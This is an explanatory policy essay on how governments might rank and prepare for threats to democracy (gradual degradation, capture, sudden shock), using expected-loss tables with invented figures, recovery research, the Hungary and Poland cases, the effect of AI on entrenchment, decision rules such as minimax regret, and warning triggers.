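Gradual degradation is the most likely trajectory in most of the calculations so far. But to decide which danger a government should prepare for most, planners also have to estimate how much each trajectory would damage democracy and how hard the damage would be to reverse. A coup that keeps its leaders in power for decades does far more damage than a few years of weak courts that the next government repairs.

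### Expected loss

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Damage can be measured in years of full democracy, meaning years at the quality the country had before its decline. A country that loses a quarter of that quality for eight years has lost two such years. The probabilities below come from the example in which AI's effects begin in year six, and the losses are invented.

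| First event within ten years | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual degradation | 13.3% | A quarter of quality for 8 years = 2 years | 0.27 years |
| Capture | 4.5% | Half for 20 years = 10 years | 0.45 years |
| Sudden shock | 4.7% | Nine-tenths for 30 years = 27 years | 1.27 years |

Degradation is the most likely of the three trajectories but has the smallest expected loss, while shock has the largest. Degradation would rank above shock only if the loss from a shock were below about 5.6 years (2 × 13.27 ÷ 4.71, using percentages to two decimal places).

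The average loss from a shock could fall that far, because the 27-year figure applies to shocks that install new rulers, and many shocks collapse. If a shock that collapses causes a loss of half a year, the average drops below 5.6 years when fewer than about one shock in five leads to lasting rule. It drops below the loss from capture when fewer than about one in three does. Powell and Thyne's success rate for coups doesn't settle how many shocks lead to lasting rule, because it includes plotters who held power for only seven days.

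Even a reliable ranking of expected losses isn't enough to divide a budget, because the best division also depends on how much spending would reduce each loss. Suppose £10 million could reduce either the expected loss from shocks by 2%, or 0.025 years, or the expected loss from degradation by 20%, or 0.053 years. The government should then spend it on degradation, even though shock has the larger expected loss.

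The two-year figure for degradation also depends on the country recovering. If capture or a coup follows instead, the loss is much larger.

### How often democracies recover, and for how long

Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, identified 98 cases between 1900 and 2022 in which a decline in democracy was soon followed by a substantial recovery. In 93% of them, the country regained or exceeded its earlier level of democracy. But Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, point out that in 36 of the 68 cases in which a country returned to roughly its old level, it was undemocratic both before the decline and after the recovery.

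The record for democracies is worse. In a January 2025 policy brief, V-Dem counted 64 declines that began in democracies between 1994 and 2023. Of the 49 whose outcome was known, 41 ended in breakdown. Even if democracy survived in all 15 undecided cases, the breakdown rate would still be 64%. About half of the democracies that broke down later recovered, usually soon. With the possible exception of Bolivia, none had returned to its earlier level of democracy after more than ten years of decline.

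These figures suggest that the three-state model used earlier is optimistic. In that model, only one degraded democracy in eleven is eventually seized. If seizure adds ten years to the loss, the average loss from degradation rises from 2 years to 2.9, and the expected loss to 0.39 years, still below capture. But if 84% of declines end in breakdown and half of those countries don't recover, about four in ten suffer a lasting loss. The average loss would then be 6 years and the expected loss 0.80, well above capture. Four in ten is probably too high, because V-Dem's cases include coups and captures, which the table counts separately, and leave out declines that stopped before they were large enough to count. Even so, degradation could easily rank second.

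Recoveries may not last either. Bianchi and her co-authors called a country's return to democracy enduring if its score on the Electoral Democracy Index fell by no more than 0.05 over the next five years. Before 1994, 82% of recoveries passed this test. Since then, only two of the 16 recoveries old enough to judge have passed, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries were undemocratic again by the sixth year. Another five recoveries were too recent to judge.

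The test is strict, however. A country that climbs from 0.40 to 0.70 and then slips to 0.64 fails it, despite keeping four-fifths of its gains. V-Dem wouldn't call a fall that small a new decline. These countries are also mostly young or poor democracies, so the 90% failure rate is an unreliable forecast for a rich one.

Bianchi and colleagues' explanations apply more widely. Loyalists of the old government keep their posts, new leaders find the powers they inherit useful, and foreign governments put less pressure on them than in the 1990s. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 by promising to limit its powers. Three years later he dismissed his prime minister and tried to replace him with Mahinda Rajapaksa, the strongman he had defeated.

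### Hungary and Poland

Hungary is a test case for V-Dem's finding that no country fully recovers after ten years. On 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament and Viktor Orbán's Fidesz won 52, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky*. So voters can end a capture after 16 years. The election law that once gave Fidesz two-thirds of the seats for 45% of the vote probably helped Tisza this time.

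Magyar's two-thirds majority lets him change the constitution, and he has moved fast. His government ended rule by emergency decree and reformed the courts, according to Volný's *Magyar mění Maďarsko rychlostí, která překvapila i europoslance*, a report on a visit by members of the European Parliament. The members praised the pace but still had questions about judicial independence and concentrated media ownership. In May, the EU announced it would release about $18.4 billion it had withheld from Orbán's government, as the Los Angeles Times' *Hungary’s Magyar vows accountability for Orbán era while holding firm on migration* (2026) reports.

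Nobody can yet say whether Hungary will return to its old level. Nord and colleagues put its fall on the Liberal Democracy Index since 2009 at 0.45, the largest of any country whose current decline followed a period of stability. If Hungary started at about 0.75, it lost 60% of its democratic quality. Over 16 years, that loss equals 9.6 years of full democracy if the whole fall came at once, or 4.8 if it came evenly. The invented figure of ten years for a capture is at the high end for Hungary, though these estimates leave out the years of repair, which would add to the loss.

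The speed of the repair also carries a risk. In July, parliament passed a constitutional amendment that ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had chosen. Sulyok signed it himself, and Orbán spoke of "tyranny", according to Pester Lloyd's *Sulyok unterzeichnet seine eigene Absetzung* (2026). In *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, Jaraczewski (2026) asks whether Magyar might break the rule of law while restoring it. The Constitutional Court has since struck down parts of a law on state assets, so it can still rule against the government. But Magyar responded that he would end the matter within days, according to Balaton Zeitung's *Magyar*.

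Poland declined less than Hungary, but its repair has been slower. The Law and Justice party (PiS) lost power in 2023 after eight years, but Donald Tusk's government can't change the constitution or override a presidential veto. About 3,000 judges got their posts through a council that PiS filled mostly with politicians' nominees. Poland's Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights have found that the council was not independent. At the end of November 2026, President Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS backed, vetoed a bill to settle the judges' status, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026).

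The bill would have declared those posts vacant and opened them to new competitions, according to TVN24's *Karol Nawrocki zawetował ustawę praworządnościową. Waldemar Żurek*. Nawrocki objected that the constitution protects judges from removal and that an ordinary law can't undo their appointments collectively. His argument is serious, even though he had a political interest in making it. The justice minister said he had a "plan B" but would not describe it.

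The Constitutional Tribunal is in worse shape. On 30 October, judges elected by parliament entered its building, although Nawrocki had refused to accept their oaths. One of them announced that she was suspending the tribunal's head and taking over. ČT24's *Nawrockého „sabotáže“ a Tuskovo řešení „silou“. Ústavní krize trvá už dekádu* reports that the tribunal now has two leaderships that don't recognise each other, and quotes an analyst who considers the government's methods borderline at best.

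The two cases suggest that repair depends on who can block it as well as on how much damage there is. Orbán's system let a two-thirds majority change almost everything, and his opponent won that majority. PiS never had such a majority, but its allies kept the presidency and the tribunal. Stopping a government from filling courts with loyalists therefore has value beyond its immediate effect, because the judges may stay for decades after the government leaves.

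### Would AI make a takeover harder to undo?

*AI amplified democratic backsliding*, which presents the pilot index of 27 countries, suggests that democratic decline may be harder to reverse than in earlier eras. Nobody has been able to test this, so the case for it rests on how past recoveries happened. V-Dem finds that in most of the recent recoveries, courts or electoral authorities still functioned, and parties, protesters and journalists resisted together. Magyar, for instance, had to build a party, reach voters through a media system that favoured Orbán and rely on officials to count the votes. A government with capable AI could identify such a challenger before he had a following. It could also use AI to replace the officials and police officers who might have changed sides, and leave its successor dependent on the same software.

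There are good reasons for doubt. Opponents can use AI to organise, and heavy surveillance has failed to save governments. East Germany had one of the largest secret police forces in history for a country of its size, and it collapsed within months in 1989. Software may also be easier to replace than people. Tusk can't dismiss 3,000 judges, but a new minister could give a ministry's AI system different instructions on her first day, if she controls it. But she would also inherit a tool that follows orders, and Sirisena's example suggests she might keep it.

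If a captured democracy has a 5% chance of recovering each year, capture lasts 20 years on average, as the table assumed. If AI halves that chance, capture lasts 40 years on average, and the expected loss from it doubles to 0.90 years. Capture would rank above shock only if the yearly chance of recovery fell below about 1.8% while the loss from a shock stayed the same. But AI that helped a ruling party stay in power would also help a junta. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to give capture and shock more weight relative to degradation than to rank capture above shock.

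### Choosing a policy without trusted probabilities

Many officials won't trust any of these probabilities but still have to choose. Suppose a government can afford only one of three policies. It could protect courts and elections, for instance by writing the structure of the highest court into the constitution, as Germany has done. It could limit concentrated control of AI by requiring several suppliers and giving parliament its own access. Or it could restrict emergency powers, for instance by making decrees expire unless parliament renews them.

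The table gives invented losses, in years of full democracy, for each policy under each trajectory. For simplicity, the policies reduce the damage a trajectory does but don't change its probability. The figure in brackets is the policy's regret, which is its loss minus the lowest loss any available policy would have achieved under the same trajectory.

| Policy | Degradation | Capture | Shock | Largest regret |
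|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect courts and elections | 1 (0) | 4 (0) | 22 (10) | 10 |
| Limit concentrated control of AI | 1.8 (0.8) | 5 (1) | 17 (5) | 5 |
| Emergency-power safeguards | 2 (1) | 10 (6) | 12 (0) | 6 |

The simplest approach is to test each policy against every scenario. One possible pass mark is cutting the unprotected loss, which is 2, 10 or 27 years depending on the scenario, by at least half. By that standard, protecting courts and elections passes for degradation and capture, while each of the other policies passes for only one scenario. The test is easy to explain, but the pass mark is arbitrary, and a policy that narrowly misses it is treated the same as one that fails badly.

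Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one for a given trajectory. Here that policy is limiting concentrated control of AI, even though it isn't the best for any of the three trajectories. The rule appeals to officials who will have to explain their choice afterwards, since it guards against having chosen very badly.

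A weakness of the method is that adding an option nobody wants can change the answer. Suppose someone proposes putting every armed unit under the president's direct command. This would cut the loss from a shock to 7 years by making army coups harder, but raise the loss from capture to 14. The largest regret is now 10 years for limiting control of AI, 15 for protecting courts, 10 for the new proposal and 6 for the emergency safeguards. The government therefore switches to the emergency safeguards, even though it rejects the new proposal.

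Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed, uses computers to test policies under thousands of combinations of assumptions. Analysts look for the conditions in which each policy does badly, then redesign it and test it again. In this example, they might hold the probabilities of degradation and capture at 13.3% and 4.5% and vary only the probability of a shock. Protecting courts has the lowest expected loss if the probability of a shock is below about 3%. Limiting control of AI has the lowest if it is between 3% and 5%, and emergency safeguards have the lowest if it is higher.

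Earlier calculations put the probability of a shock anywhere from 1.4% to 11.8%, which is too wide a range to settle the choice, so it is more useful to look for a better package. An expiry date for decrees costs little, so the government might be able to add the emergency safeguards to its protection of courts and elections. If the two sets of measures don't interfere with each other, the losses fall to 1, 4 and 12 years, the lowest in every column. However, a package can look robust across thousands of computer runs only because the analysts left the way it fails out of their model.

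### Warning indicators and triggers

A government can also postpone some of its spending until a danger grows. To do this, it needs warning indicators, which are measurements that tend to change before or during a decline, and triggers, which are the indicator values at which somebody has to act. Officials should agree on both in advance, because each step of a slow decline looks only slightly worse than the last, and in a crisis the people who must act may be the ones under threat.

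Any trigger will produce false alarms and misses. Suppose an indicator gives a warning before 80% of real events and also in 10% of the years when nothing follows. With a yearly rate of 2% for degradation and 0.1% for shocks, 10,000 country-years would look like this:

| | Gradual degradation | Sudden shock |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 200 | 10 |
| Correct warnings | 160 | 8 |
| Misses | 40 | 2 |
| False alarms | 980 | 999 |
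| Share of warnings that are correct | 14% | 0.8% |

The indicator is equally good for degradation and shocks, but shocks are so rare that almost every warning of one is false. If officials waited for two independent indicators to agree, the share of degradation warnings that are correct would rise to 57%, but missed cases would rise from 40 to 72.

The less reliable the warning, the less drastic the response should therefore be. If a measure would save five years of full democracy when a shock really is coming, a warning that is right 0.8% of the time justifies losing up to 0.04 years of full democracy, or about two weeks, to that measure. Keeping parliament in session over a weekend is well within that limit, but suspending an elected president is not.

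Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, continuously tracks threats to American democracy with its *Authoritarian Threat Index*. Each weekday it surveys a random part of a pool of about 1,000 scholars, then calculates a rolling average that accounts for when people answered and checks the data for sudden breaks. The survey has some protection against bias because it asks fairly concrete questions and includes five other countries for comparison, according to Protect Democracy's *About the Authoritarian Threat Index*. In 2019, only two responses, or 0.3%, gave the highest threat rating.

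The index is better suited to detecting slow decline than shocks. Suppose scholars' daily rating jumps from 50 to 80 on the morning of a coup. After three days, an unweighted 30-day average would have risen by only three points. A test for sudden breaks would detect the jump sooner, but still after the coup had begun. Experts on American politics have predicted about twice as many bad events as occurred, so a trigger should depend on a sustained change in the rating rather than its level.

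Slow decline produces many weak signals because it consists of many public acts, each with a possible innocent explanation. Suppose ten such signals appear, each 1.5 times as likely if a decline is under way as if it isn't. If they are independent, they raise the probability of decline from 2% to 54%. If five of them only repeat what the others showed, the probability rises to 13%. Coup plotters hide their preparations, so a shock may give one signal or none. Even a signal 20 times as likely before a coup as at other times raises the probability of a coup from 0.1% to only about 2%.

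Triggers for slow decline can therefore track the cumulative fall, but they have to activate early, since most reversals come around the end of the first electoral cycle. For a country that loses 0.03 a year on the electoral index, a trigger set at a total fall of 0.05 would activate in the second year, two years before V-Dem lists the country. Because an early trigger produces more false alarms, it should lead to something mild, such as a public inquiry by a committee with an opposition majority.

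Indices also need checking against events. El-Hage, Jamal and Piaggio (2026) argue that composite scores can fail to show when a gradual decline becomes a breakdown. International IDEA's *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2026) describes monthly reports on events in 173 countries, each rated on a five-point scale from exceptionally positive to exceptionally negative. A panel could require both a falling index and two strongly negative events within a year. For AI-driven erosion, it could add the audits of automated decisions described earlier.

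For shocks, it is often best if the first unlawful or exceptional act triggers the response automatically. If the executive declares an emergency, parliament could meet within 24 hours without being summoned, and the decree could lapse after seven days unless members vote for it. South Korea's members reached their chamber in time partly because soldiers hesitated. Letting members meet and vote elsewhere would make the next parliament less dependent on soldiers hesitating.

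A government that knows the threshold for a published trigger can stay just below it. Random audits help, as does a committee that can act on patterns the rules don't cover. Several bodies that the executive doesn't appoint should also hold the power to declare that a trigger has been met, because an executive with control over that declaration could withhold it.
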